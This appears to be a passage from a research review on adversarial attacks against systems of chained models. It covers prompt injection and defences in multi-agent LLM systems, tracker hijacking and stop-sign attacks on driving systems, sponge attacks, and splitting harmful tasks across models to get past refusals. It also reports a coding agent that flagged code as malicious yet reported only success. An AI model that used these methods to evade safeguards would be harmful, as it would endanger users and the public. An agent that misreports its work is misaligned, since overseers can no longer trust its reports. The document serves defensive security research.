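In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a wider mix of restrictions on a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator assigns work to five other agents, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. Paul and Nandy identified 14 routes of attack in four groups and wrote 50 malicious texts for each route. They tried these on three language models from 2024 and reported the highest of the three success rates. An attack counted as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

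They added four defences to a system that otherwise relied on warnings in the agents' prompts:

- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a provenance record to every message between agents. The record names the agent that wrote the message, the task, and the earlier contributors. Agents quarantine unsigned messages.
- Boundary checks test each message's format and length, and a classifier looks for hidden instructions.
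- Least privilege gives each agent access only to the tools for its role.
- A monitor compares the traffic between agents with the expected pattern.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with each defence alone and with all four together.

| Defence | Through user input | Through tool outputs | Through messages between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
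| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Least privilege | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy state that overall success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the last row averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes in each group.

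The defences address different weaknesses. Least privilege blocked every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but 34% of attacks through tool outputs still succeeded, presumably because a deceived agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use. Signing had no effect on those attacks because a poisoned document reaches the agent through a legitimate tool.

Signing did reduce attacks through messages by 91%, but this figure may not hold in practice. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. An agent that has obeyed a poisoned document can still put a valid signature on its own harmful output, a case that Paul and Nandy do not discuss. The provenance record would help only if the receiving agent used it to decide how far to trust the content. (Signed records can also help investigators trace an attack afterwards.)

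The experiment also only partly tests the fourth view, because the traffic monitor and the classifier in the boundary checks are both detectors. The boundary checks did the most against attacks through tool outputs, which were the most successful group of attacks, but the paper does not separate the classifier's effect from that of the format and length limits.

Paul and Nandy revised their malicious texts to get past the warnings in the prompts, but not to get past the four defences. The 4.2% is therefore weak evidence about adaptive attackers, who they acknowledge may do better. They also tested only one system. They measured a delay of 225 milliseconds in a workflow that normally takes 4.8 seconds, and a false-positive rate of 2.3% for the classifier, but not how many useful tasks the protected system completed. CaMeL's largest drawback is that it reduces task completion, so the experiment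 can't show that these defences have smaller drawbacks than CaMeL.

### Wrong values in permitted fields

These restrictions control where data comes from and where it may go, but they can't detect an incorrect value. Suppose the first model in the invoice system reads 1,200 as 12,000, by mistake or because of an adversarial perturbation. The wrong number would still be in the right field, with an accurate label and a valid signature. A policy that accepts only trusted amounts would block it, but would also block every other invoice, because invoices come from outside the company. Relaxing the policy to let invoices through would let the wrong amount through too.

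The cheque reader has the same problem, since its purpose is to turn an untrusted photograph into a number that other software acts on. The fourth view is therefore less useful for a pipeline of image or malware classifiers than for an agent with many tools, where an attacker usually wants an action that the user never requested.

Language-model agents are also vulnerable. Garby and colleagues built an agent with stricter tracking than CaMeL's, and it failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a milder example, in which planted calendar data can't add a new action but can change the text of an email the agent was already going to send.

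An attacker can also use false data to control which branch of a fixed plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues misled the model that reads the screen, so the agent followed a branch the privileged model had written for a different situation. They tried two cross-checks, one against the web page's underlying code and one by a second model, but their attacks got past both.

Defenders of the view can reply that these attackers have much less power than before, since they can distort an action or choose between planned ones but can't invent new ones. Foerster and colleagues add that a person can inspect a complete plan before it runs. Garby and colleagues regard the replaced payment file as a limit of information-flow defences in general, because similar cases have arisen in several independently built systems. To catch a false amount, a system needs some evidence of the true one, such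 as the original purchase order, which means adding the kind of cross-check that the second view recommends.

### Writing the policies and making exceptions

Someone also has to write the policies. For AgentDojo alone, CaMeL has 28 policies for tools that change something, such as sending money or deleting a file, and Nikolaou and colleagues count another 46 tools whose outputs need labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because a model that plans in advance can't look at an output to see how to use it. A company would have to repeat this work for its own tools and revise it whenever a tool changed.

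Some rules are also hard to express. CaMeL checks each action separately, so it has no natural way to require that every incident ticket is eventually closed. An extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs and sends a faulty plan back for repair. It caught all seven unsafe plans in a test where a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though Nikolaou and colleagues, who developed CaMeLoT, chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express. CaMeLoT can't replace checks during the run, because some facts, such as who currently has access to a shared file, are unknown beforehand. It fully reproduced 22 of the 28 policies.

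The tracking software can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a program leaves a variable unchanged because a secret bank balance is high, the old value reveals something about the balance but is still labeled public. Their own system has a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak.

The main reply to the objection that restrictions prevent useful work is that a system can allow explicit exceptions. In Garby and colleagues' agent, the privileged model can mark specific untrusted data as acceptable when it writes the plan, before an attacker's text can influence it. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 harmless runs with these exceptions and 30 without them. The exceptions also made the two successful payment attacks possible, since the agent blocked that attack without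 them. A system can also ask the user to approve doubtful actions, but Costa and colleagues warn that users tire of frequent requests and that attackers can trick them into approving.

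## Whether an attack on one model reaches the system's output

The value of these defences depends on how often an attack on one component changes what the whole system does. If the other components usually cancel the attack's effect, tests on single models overstate the danger. In 2017 one group of researchers wrote that there was "no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles". Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe this claim in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* as one of the early beliefs that later work overturned. The opposing view is that an attacker who plans for the other components can find a change that still affects the system's output. The magnification rule can't settle this, because it gives the largest effect a change could have, and real attacks may have a much smaller effect.

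### Averaging over transformations

Researchers first had this argument about cameras. A perturbation computed for one digital image often stops working once someone prints the image and photographs it from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a set T of changes that the input may undergo, such as rotation, rescaling and noise, and looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

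average over t in T of [log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x))].

The first term is the model's confidence in the attacker's chosen answer after transformation t. The second measures how different the altered image looks from the original after the same transformation, and λ sets the weight of that difference. At each step the attacker draws some random transformations, calculates which pixel changes would help under each one, and adjusts the image in the average direction.

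Altered versions of 1,000 images produced the chosen answer under an average of 96.4% of random transformations. Athalye and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Withstanding a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image.

A component that crops, resizes or compresses its input also applies a transformation. The same method can therefore produce an attack that survives a pipeline's first stage, if the attacker knows enough about that stage to imitate it.

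### The attack on the cheque reader

Collado and Stangl studied an attacker who can't imitate the first stage. In the cheque reader described earlier, a text locator called CRAFT makes the crops and a Microsoft model reads them. The attacker sees the crops but has no copy of CRAFT. The attacker also has full access to the reading model's image encoder, which converts the picture into numbers, but not to the part that writes out the text.

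Perturbing the crop until the reader returns the wrong amount, then pasting it back into the photograph, usually fails because the perturbation can change where CRAFT draws its box. Each pixel's change suits its exact position, so if the box moves by a few pixels, the reader receives the pattern shifted, perhaps with one edge missing.

Collado and Stangl's method, Keep on Swimming, repeatedly checks whether CRAFT's box has moved. The attacker runs a fixed number of attack steps on the current crop, pastes the result back, and sends the whole photograph through CRAFT again. If the box has not moved, the attacker stops if the system returns the target amount and runs more steps otherwise. If the box has moved, the attacker continues from the new crop, which still contains much of the earlier perturbation, without needing to know why CRAFT moved the box.

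They compared this with the plain attack and with a version of expectation over transformation that averages over ten random crops. The table also gives the average number of single-character edits needed to turn the system's answer into the target amount.

| Attack | Success on the full cheque | Edits from target, crop sent straight to the reader | Edits from target, full cheque | Average time |
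|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack on the reader | 5% | 0.7 | 4.8 | 50 s |
| Averaged over random crops | 25% | 0.85 | 2.25 | 375 s |
| Keep on Swimming | 80% | 0.05 | 1.1 | 85 s |

The first row supports the sceptics, because a test of the reader alone would have made the system look much weaker than it was. The plain attack came within 0.7 edits of its target when the reader received the crop directly, but only within 4.8 edits when the photograph had to pass through CRAFT. The third row shows that little of this protection remained once the attacker could check each attempt against CRAFT. Averaging over crops did worse and needed a slightly larger perturbation, probably because it covers many crops that CRAFT would never make.

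The percentages come from only 20 attack samples and represent 1, 5 and 16 successes. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92% for Keep on Swimming and from 11% to 47% for the averaged attack. It is fairly certain that Keep on Swimming succeeds more often, but unclear by how much. Collado and Stangl used only cheques on which CRAFT had found the amount correctly, and they don't report how many queries the attack needs, which matters to an operator who limits queries. They say a substitute for the reader's encoder would also work, but they used the real one. They also tried a general black-box attack that treated the whole system as one model, but it reached its target only with changes that anyone looking at the cheque would notice.

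The method also requires that the attacker can put the first stage's output back into the original input, which is easy when that output is a crop. Collado and Stangl, who work for HiddenLayer, are "confident" that the attack will carry over to agent systems, but this is conjecture, and they leave attacks on combinations of language models to future work. In one of their examples, the first model extracts quotations from a document and the second answers questions from them. An attacker could put a quotation back where it came from, but it's harder to see how they would put an altered summary back into the document it summarises.

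Some separate evidence suggests that extra stages don't reliably weaken text-based attacks. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) ran the same attack, designed to make a system leak secrets, on single agents and on multi-agent versions of the same workflow. GPT-5.4 leaked secrets in 11% of runs as a single agent and in 69% when several agents shared the work. However, the effect depended on the model, and because the attack was not Keep on Swimming, the result doesn't test Collado and Stangl's conjecture.

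### Why trackers absorb missed detections

Driving systems offer better evidence, because researchers can check whether the car brakes, crashes or runs a stop sign. In the usual design, a detector finds objects in each camera frame, a tracker links the detections into paths, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planner decides what the car should do.

Detectors make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so trackers have rules for ignoring brief errors. A tracker starts following an object only after it has appeared in H frames in a row, and drops it only after R frames without a match. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended settings that give H = 6 and R = 60 for a camera recording 30 frames a second. If an attacker hides the car in front for one second, the tracker keeps estimating the car's position from its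 last known speed.

To delete the track, the attacker has to hide the car for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98%, which no attack had reached. Even 98% may be too low, because if the frames were independent, an attack with that success rate per frame would hide the car in all 60 only about 30% of the time. At 90% per frame, the chance would be under 0.2%.

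An attack called tracker hijacking exploits the car's object tracker. It erases the detector's box around a vehicle and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The new box is close enough to the expected position that the tracker matches it to the same vehicle, which now seems to be moving sideways. When the attack stops, the tracker's estimate has drifted so far that the real vehicle no longer matches it. The false track can last for R frames, or two seconds, while the real vehicle has no track until the detector has found it in H new frames.

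An attacker could hijack the tracker to make a parked car seem to pull out, which might cause an emergency stop, or to make the car in front seem to leave the lane, which might cause a crash. When three frames were attacked, hijacking succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only erased the detection box succeeded at most 25% of the time. A single frame was enough in 30% to 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave to new detections. Jia and colleagues tested the attacks on 20 video clips, which they selected by hand from a random 100 and altered digitally. They counted an attack as successful when the vehicle lost its track, and didn't test what a planner would then do.

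### Stop signs in simulation

Few researchers had tested whether an attack on one model reaches the system's output. Shen and colleagues surveyed work on driving systems and found that only about a quarter of it measured effects on the whole system. For work on camera-based object detection, the share was 7%.

Three published attacks that hide stop signs were tested in a simulator under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. One hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. Over its best 50 consecutive frames, each attack hid the sign in all or nearly all of them, and for two of the attacks this happened at 10 mph. Yet two attacks never made the car run the sign, and the third did so only at 10 mph. The tracker had started following the sign from further away, where the attacks were weaker, and still held the track when the car had to brake. At 10 mph the car spent long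 enough near the sign for the track to expire.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of attack and detector. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from a real road, measured how often each detector missed them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car. The best attack had a success rate of 71% against its detector. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks caused any violation that the car would not have committed without the attack.

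Much of the gap between 71% and zero comes from how the 71% was calculated. It averages over nine distance bands out to 45 metres, and the detector missed even an unaltered sign in all five bands beyond 20 metres. Scored in the same way, an ordinary stop sign would have a "success rate" of 66%. The attack had very little effect on the detector, so the tracker had little to correct. Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulation also dropped detections at random, frame by frame. Real misses probably come in runs, which would make a track easier to delete, so the zero may understate the risk.

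They then redesigned the attacks around the whole car, with two changes. First, they weighted each sign size by how often it appears as a car approaches, whereas earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for all sizes equally. A sign's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed records many frames with a small sign and few with a large one. The number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s². Second, they ignored distances at which hiding the sign is useless, either because the car is already too close to stop or because the sign is too far away for the detector to find anyway.

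The table leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes passed the stop line even with an unaltered sign.

| Detector | Sign missed in the critical range, old attack | Sign missed, redesigned attack | Violations, old attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 33% | 85% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 34% | 66% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 27% | 57% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

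The average violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points, although each figure comes from only ten runs and the 10% figure required an extra adjustment to the attack. Neither change was nearly as effective alone. The attacker needed full access to the detector but only rough knowledge of the rest of the system, mainly the braking distance and a cautious guess about the tracker.

The old attacks sometimes worked even without being redesigned. With other tracker and braking settings at 35 mph, one of them caused violations in 18% of runs on average, compared with 98% for its redesigned version. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs before it was redesigned and 82% after. Later stages therefore protect against an attacker who ignores them, but how much depends on settings that the manufacturer probably chose for other reasons.

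### Commercial cars and remembered signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published hiding attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 sold in the United States. Since they had no access to the cars' software, they designed the patterns on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Of 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

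The team suspected that the cars keep signs in memory after detecting them. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these systems store a sign until the car has passed its location.

Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose the car has m separate chances to store a sign as it approaches, and an attack works at each with probability f. An attacker hiding a sign must succeed every time, which has probability f^m, while an attacker faking one needs to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. For f = 0.5 and m = 5, these probabilities are 3% and 97%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the three hiding attacks this way, for an attacker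 with full access to the detector, average success fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45%, and from 48% to 5%. A fake-sign attack from one of the same papers scored 88%. The calculation treats the chances as independent, so these figures are estimates, not measurements on cars.

Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The simpler explanation for many of the failures is that patterns designed on public detectors did not fool the cars' own detectors. The tests also took place at 5 mph, which gave each camera far more chances to detect the sign than it would have in normal traffic.

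The prediction about fake signs has held up better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested altered signs on two commercial systems, clearing the memory between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success on the road against one commercial system. Both sets of tests went only as far as the dashboard display. A wrong speed limit there is the recognition system's final output, but in a car that adjusts its own speed it would be an intermediate one.

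### Driving results from 2026

Recent attacks mostly try to create false objects or false movement, which trackers are less able to filter out. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked only the detector, flooding it with small false boxes. The attack lowered HOTA, a score that combines how well a tracker finds objects and how consistently it identifies them, from 53–56% to 15–17% with the YOLOv3 detector, and to 25–27% with YOLOv4.

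Wu, Chan and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise the tracker. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, despite that paper's title, because hiding an object takes R frames and creating one takes only H. But Wu, Chan and colleagues' scores don't show what a car would do. When their attack used one fixed perturbation for all frames, most of the false objects were birds or chairs, which a system that tracks vehicles would often discard.

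Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, followed the error through to the planner. They designed a fixed camouflage pattern for a vehicle. As another car drives past, its view of the pattern changes, and its detector places the vehicle a little further towards the road in each frame. The tracker registers this as steady movement, so the prediction module forecasts that the vehicle will cut in. The planner braked hard in up to 87.5% of scenarios. This figure comes from camouflage rendered onto recorded traffic scenes, not from painted cars.

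The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's tracker, prediction module or planner, but does need access to the detector or a similar one to practise on. When designing the attack, the attacker uses a planner to find which direction of false movement would cause the most trouble. General knowledge of how driving systems work can thus replace detailed knowledge of the target.

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), an attacking car shares falsified sensor data with other cars, which made a simulated victim brake on a clear road or fail to brake for a stopped vehicle. The victim responded to every frame, so the simulation could show errors building up as the car moved. A tracker may filter out a one-frame error, but it can't reverse a wrong turn the car has already made. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks models that go directly from camera images to driving decisions,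 also notes that small early deviations can accumulate into later failures.

Newer trackers carry information from frame to frame inside a single network. According to *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), this smooths out changes to isolated frames, but the paper's attacks target the information carried forward. Most of these results come from simulators or recorded scenes, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for testing on physical vehicles that respond to the attack as it happens.

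### Knowledge, feedback and time to adapt

The two sides have mostly tested different attackers. The attacks that failed to reach the system's output were usually designed for one component and never checked against the rest. The successful ones came from attackers who knew roughly how the other stages worked, or who could observe their effect and try again.

Attackers often need only partial knowledge of the system. Collado and Stangl's attacker had no copy of the first stage, and Wang, Luo and colleagues' attacker needed to know little more than a braking distance. Not knowing the component under attack seems to be a bigger obstacle, judging by the 28 failures on commercial cars. Attackers exploiting a pipeline's routing also need to know its layout, and Li and colleagues' grey-box attacker measures each component's running time too.

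An attacker can use feedback from a system to make up for not knowing how it works. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that check political claims by searching for evidence and comparing it with the claim. The attacker saw only the verdict, true or false, and had ten queries per claim. One language model reworded the claim without changing its meaning, and a second studied the failures and revised the first model's instructions.

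| Fact-checking system | Older word-level attacks, designed on a substitute model | Rewording, instructions never revised | Rewording, instructions revised after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | at most 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ICL | at most 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Perplexity | at most 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |

The rewording attack made better changes and could also try them on the real system until one worked, so the increase from the first column to the second combines both effects. The increase from the second column to the third shows the effect of learning from failures alone, which was largest against ICL, at 10 percentage points. The attacker learned from these failures without knowing which stage had caused them.

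The more time attackers have, the more feedback they can use. Each claim took 45 to 90 seconds and cost 30 to 50 cents, so an attacker could easily repeat the process for hundreds of claims. Someone attacking a passing car has only a few seconds on the road, but can buy the same model and practise on it for months. An operator can limit some of this feedback. Hiding intermediate outputs would have kept the crop positions from Collado and Stangl's attacker, and a limit on queries would slow both attacks, though Bethany and colleagues' attacker needed only ten.

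Adding a stage can also help, at least at first. When Bethany and colleagues put a language model in front of each fact-checker to simplify the wording of claims, attack success fell by about half on Verifact and Perplexity and by two thirds on ICL. They don't report what happens when the attacker revises the rewording with the simplifier in place, a test that the first stage of the cheque reader failed.

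## Whether the links between models create weaknesses of their own

The attacks in the previous section begin by fooling one model, and their effect depends on how far the error spreads. Evtimov and colleagues' findings about the code between models point to another danger, which is that tests of each model alone are likely to miss an attack that is possible only because the models are joined. Researchers have published several attacks that they describe as this kind, though some depend on the links far more than others.

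### Steering work into the costly branch

The clearest case is an attack on cost. Li and colleagues developed AESOP, which alters an image so that a branching pipeline does as much work as possible. The cost of processing an input x is a sum over the components that x activates:

C(x) = sum over activated components v of c_v × n_v

Here c_v is the computation needed to run component v once, and n_v is the number of items it must process. Earlier attacks of this kind targeted one model chosen in advance, usually the object detector, and tried to increase its computation. AESOP first estimates how much an attacker could increase the computation along each path through the pipeline. It then looks for a small perturbation that makes the detector report many objects of the type that the gate sends down the most vulnerable path.

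In the traffic-camera pipeline, recognising one person takes 10.4 billion arithmetic operations and reading one number plate takes 332.0 billion. An image that makes the detector report 80 non-existent people therefore adds 832 billion operations, while one that makes it report 80 non-existent cars adds 26,560 billion. Counting only the detector's errors would make the two images seem equally harmful, because each causes 80. In Li and colleagues' worked example, sending work to the person branch multiplies total computation by 41, compared with 1,254 for the car branch.

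Their detailed measurements show a smaller gap, 336-fold against 983-fold. Dividing the total work by the number of detected objects gives about 3 billion operations per person and 10 billion per car, so the plate reader in that test apparently needed much less computation. The person branch caused the longer delay (305-fold against 87-fold) because its many small jobs ran mostly one after another. Which branch is worst therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to increase the computing bill or delay the answer.

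Li and colleagues compared AESOP with three earlier attacks on five pipelines. The table gives the computation under each attack, and the delay under AESOP, as multiples of their normal levels.

| Pipeline | Computation, best earlier attack | Computation, AESOP | Delay, AESOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 103 | 329 | 303 |
| Wildlife monitoring | 22 | 2,028 | 419 |
| Smart-home alerts | 7.5 | 870 | 2.0 |
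| Expressway surveillance | 117 | 2,407 | 263 |
| Missing-child alerts | 112 | 622 | 4.9 |

The traffic figure matches the run that targeted the person branch, which would explain why it is below 983. The smart-home and missing-child pipelines slowed much less because both end in a large language model that takes several seconds even for a clean image. Their operators might notice little delay while the computation behind each answer grew several hundredfold.

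These figures assume full access to the models. In the grey-box test, the attacker designed the images using one detector and used them against two others. Computation rose between 3.6-fold and 58-fold, although the missing-child pipeline ran slightly faster than normal. The 58-fold increase came from attacking the smaller of the two detectors. A detector that needs less computation lowers the pipeline's normal total, so the same extra work is a larger multiple of it.

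Li and colleagues attribute the gap between 117 and 2,407 entirely to where AESOP directs the attack, but their comparison of partial versions supports this less clearly. On the wildlife pipeline, a version that treated all branches alike still multiplied the computation by 1,915, compared with 2,029 for the full attack, so choosing the path added only 6%. Choosing the path mattered much more on the traffic pipeline, where treating all branches alike cut the increase from 983-fold to 412-fold. But even the partial version, unlike the earlier attacks, pushed the detector towards types of object that the pipeline processes further. Both versions therefore exploit the links between models, since most of the extra work takes place in components that the attacker never fooled.

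The five pipelines used untrained model weights, which made it easier to try many layouts. Training does not change how many operations a given network design needs per item, but it could change how easily an attacker can steer the detector. Li and colleagues therefore also built a traffic pipeline from fully trained models.

### Thresholds, queues and filters

The main test of the trained pipeline used only about ten images. The attack raised the total computation about 66-fold. This was far less than in the worked example, but enough to make the system useless.

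| Configuration | Images per second | Plates processed | Items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Higher confidence threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Higher threshold and batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Batching and bounded queues | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| All three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

A confidence threshold discards detections with low confidence scores, on the assumption that false detections tend to score low. AESOP's search for a perturbation raises the detector's confidence scores for the false cars, so 60% of them survived when the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.5. Batching processes the false cars faster but does not reduce their number.

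A bounded queue, which holds a limited number of items and drops new arrivals when it is full, restored more than half of the normal speed. But in the configuration without the higher threshold, the pipeline dropped 96.7% of all detections, compared with none on clean images. An operator watching only the speed would think the system had largely recovered. Li and colleagues infer that a real system would miss about 96% of passing vehicles during an attack, because the queue drops real and false detections alike. This is plausible, but nearly all the dropped detections were false, and the paper doesn't report how many real vehicles the system lost.

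In a second test, the attacker altered only some of 100 images. A single altered image cut the speed by about half, from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second. Adding random noise to every image or smoothing every image brought the speed back to between 0.52 and 0.58. Batching with a higher threshold reached 0.69, so ordinary measures may be enough when attacks are rare, but they were not enough when the attacker altered ten images. In that case, a filter trained to recognise attacked images caught eight of the ten in every run, but the two it missed still kept the speed down to 0.18 images per second.

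### Harmful tasks split between models

An attacker can also combine the models themselves. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied harmful tasks that contain a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful one. A capable model refuses the whole task, and a weak model with little safety training cannot do it. The attacker can complete the task by giving the difficult part to the capable model and the harmful part to the weak one. The capable model never produces anything harmful, so training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably would not stop the attack.

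The largest test contained 300 requests for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of them, while neither succeeded on more than about 3% alone. The 3% includes attempts in which one model did both parts, so the benefit came from combining models and not just from dividing the task. The benefit varied a lot between weak models. With the same capable partner, Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24% to 50%, but Mixtral 8x7B's rose only from 25% to 31%. A language model wrote the problems and another judged the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large enough that its direction is probably right.

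Newer models are open to the same strategy. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model broke each question into harmless-looking ones and combined the answers, the score rose to 45.3%, and an improved version of the attack reached 50.6%. Part of this rise didn't depend on GPT-5's help, since random guessing would score more than 1.3%.

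The best jailbreak of GPT-5 scored 18.7%, far below the score for the split task. Against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best jailbreak scored 47% and the improved split attack 46%. These results fit Jones and colleagues' expectation that combining models will remain useful to attackers even if jailbreaking becomes expensive or impossible.

### Misplaced trust between agents

Agents act on one another's reports, which gives an attacker another way to attack the system. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this as a confused deputy problem, an old computer-security term for a program being tricked into misusing its legitimate powers. An agent that reads a hostile web page may repeat the page's claims in its status report. The orchestrator then treats those claims as a trusted account of what happened and plans the next step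 based on them.

One study tested three widely used multi-agent frameworks with four models from 2024, and counted an attack as successful if the system ran the attacker's code. Hostile web pages succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator, while prompt injections from earlier research succeeded in at most 1%. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported only that it had succeeded. The warning never reached the orchestrator, so the orchestrator ordered the agent to run the code.

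However, the difference between 1% and 45–64% doesn't measure the effect of the links alone, because the new attacks also used different wording. Triedman and colleagues report no test of that wording on a single agent with the same tools. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, came closer to a fair comparison by testing whether 18 models would install the same malicious program when the request came from different sources. Seventeen models installed it when the user asked directly, 15 when the request was in a document they retrieved, and all 18 when another agent asked. Most of the weakness was therefore already in the individual models, although one model that had resisted the user and three that had resisted the document did comply with another agent.

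*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined how orchestrators decide which agent to trust. In each task, an orchestrator could consult four agents, one of which had a risky goal. Each agent had a label identifying its model. When the researchers reversed the labels showing which agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, without changing the agents themselves, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky agent's answer rose from 25.9% to 74.6%.

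Across 16 systems, the orchestrator still acted on the risky answer in an average of 72.0% of cases where another agent's evidence contradicted it. A risky agent kept control after a contradiction in only 760 of the paper's 27,826 runs, or under 3%. More often, the orchestrator received no contradicting evidence. Even when it had to consult all four agents, it received no evidence against any of their answers in 48.8% of tasks.

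The software that connects the agents had a large effect on whether a safer answer was visible to the orchestrator. One was visible in 65.6% of tasks with OpenCode but only 20.0% with OpenClaw, even when every requested agent had started work. The two programs did not run all the same models, which may account for part of the difference. Within OpenClaw, a safer answer was visible in 61.0% of tasks with GLM-5.2 but only 7.0% with Minimax-M2.5.

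### Combining software, hardware and model flaws

The models in a pipeline also depend on ordinary software and on the machines that run them. *Cascade* describes a red-teaming framework that searches for ways to combine weaknesses in models, software and hardware. The framework draws on about 100 published attacks on models and 100 known software flaws, as well as hardware attacks. Its main case study is a chatbot pipeline in which one component rewords the user's request, a guardrail model decides whether the request is safe, and a third model writes the answer.

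The attack disables the rewording component through a software flaw, and the pipeline continues without it because the component is optional. A hardware fault then corrupts the guardrail's copy of the request, so the guardrail approves a text that differs from the one the answering model receives. Finally, a jailbreak overcomes the answering model's refusals. The first two steps exploit assumptions about the links between components. The first assumption is that the pipeline can safely skip a missing stage, and the second is that two components with copies of the same request are processing the same text.

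The paper calculates overall success rates of 57% to 77% by multiplying separate estimates. For one variant, it multiplies a 97.3% chance of causing the hardware fault, a figure taken from other research, by an 82% chance of getting past the guardrail and an 82% chance of a successful jailbreak, giving 65%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker always disables the rewording component. The attacker also needs to run programs on the same physical machine as the pipeline. The case study shows how the steps of such an attack could be combined, but gives little evidence of how often it would work against a real service.

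### Attacks that composition removes

*Cascade* acknowledges that joining models can also block attacks. A component that rewords requests can spoil a jailbreak that depends on exact wording. Specialised models make it harder to exploit a general model's false statements, and spreading the work over several machines hinders attackers trying to extract secrets by observing the hardware. In the paper's tests, the guardrail blocked 63% of the harmful requests that the answering model had failed to refuse. The attacker needed a chain of three weaknesses because the other components blocked a direct attack.

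AESOP reports a similar result for Phantom Sponges, an earlier attack that floods a detector with candidate objects. The attack reduced total computation to 73% of normal on the smart-home pipeline and to 96% on the wildlife pipeline. The components that need a lot of computation came after the detector, and the extra objects did not reach them. An operator who had tested only the detector would have overestimated the danger from Phantom Sponges and had no warning of AESOP's own attack.

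Adding a component therefore tends to hinder attackers who plan for a single model and to give new options to those who plan for the whole pipeline. Few experiments measure the net effect. *From Monoliths to Swarms* comes closest, and its result depended on the model.

### Which of the four views could have stopped these attacks

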